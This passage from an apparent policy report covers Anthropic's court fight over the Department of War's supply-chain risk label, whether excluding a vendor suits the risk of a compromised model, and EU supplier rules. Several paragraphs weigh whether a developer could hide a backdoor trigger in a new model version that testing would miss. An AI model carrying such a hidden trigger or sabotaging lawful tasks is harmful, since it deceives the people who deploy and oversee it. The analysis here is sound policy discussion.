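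Anthropic answered that it cannot see, change or switch off a model once it is running on the department's systems. The department and its contractors also test each new version before they use it. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that nobody rebutted this evidence. The department then dropped its claim about remote access and argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version.

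#### Two courts, two laws

The California court held that section 3252 is aimed at hidden sabotage, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. It also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism without first giving it a chance to respond. The court thought the stated reasons looked like a pretext, partly because Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. The department conceded that it had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic.

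The D.C. Circuit's majority read the 2018 Act more broadly, holding that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports the court's answer on remote access, which was that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the department cannot keep using old versions forever. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean deceptive acts, as do the words beside it, such as "sabotage".

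The two decisions are compatible on the definition of a supply-chain risk, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. The two courts disagree about whether the government retaliated against speech.

For now, the California order blocks the ban on business with contractors and the order to all federal agencies. The D.C. Circuit's decision keeps Claude out of the department's information systems, including where contractors would supply it. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Congress may also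 change the law. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that next year's defence bill would prevent the department from designating an American company for declining contract terms.

### Does exclusion suit the risk of compromise?

Excluding a supplier that may be hostile is a reasonable control, because no test can show that its model has no backdoors, so the buyer has to judge the people who made it. The ban on DeepSeek's models follows this logic. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the "supply-chain risk" label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

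The department's best argument against Anthropic follows from the same logic, because the department's tests of each new version of Claude could easily miss a well-hidden trigger. The department also has a fair concern about availability, since a commander needs to know that a model will carry out a lawful task in the middle of an operation. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. He also filed a brief supporting the department in the D.C. Circuit.

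But any developer could hide a trigger in a new version of its model. The department conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so replacing Claude would leave it with the same risk from the next supplier. The evidence of hostile intent was also weak. Anthropic took no action after its executive's question about the operation, and its chief executive told the department that the company had no objection to that use. Anthropic also argued openly about contract terms for months, which a company planning sabotage would have had little reason to do.

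The government's conduct is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. By April, other parts of the government were working with the company on its new Mythos model. Anthropic had also offered to help the department move to another supplier. Lawfare argues that the government didn't need extraordinary powers to stop using a vendor, and the California court noted that the department was free to choose another.

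The record suggests a dispute over who sets the terms of use more than a fear of tampering. The department had a legitimate interest in finding a supplier that did not impose limits on use, and the D.C. Circuit has so far held that the 2018 Act lets the department exclude a supplier for that purpose. But the exclusion did little for security, because it left the department just as unable to inspect the next model. Judge Henderson warned that it also pressures the replacement supplier, which must accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

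The case also matters to customers outside government, because it shows that a supplier can become unavailable for political reasons. Treasury staff lost access to Anthropic's models within about a week of the president's order. As with an outage, the remedy is to have a second provider that has already been tested.

### Enforcement, cost and small suppliers

The European rules have seen little enforcement yet. No regulator can penalise a missing Article 25 agreement before December 2027, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026. DORA is further along, as European financial supervisors named 19 technology companies as critical suppliers in November 2025, which puts them under direct oversight. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

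A common objection is that such rules burden small suppliers more than large ones. If the firm behind the records tool has 30 financial customers, and each one's audit and questions take two days a year, the work takes 60 days, or more than a quarter of one employee's working year. A large cloud company can spread this cost over thousands of customers. If small firms give up on financial customers as a result, insurers will depend even more on the same few large suppliers.

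The laws ease some of the compliance burden. DORA's detailed rules let financial firms share an audit, so 30 insurers could send one examiner instead of 30. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, small firms must still report, but they face no fine for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline. Postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules saves suppliers money for now, but it leaves their customers without a right to a written agreement for another 16 months. An insurer planning a high-risk system can still ask for one while choosing a supplier.
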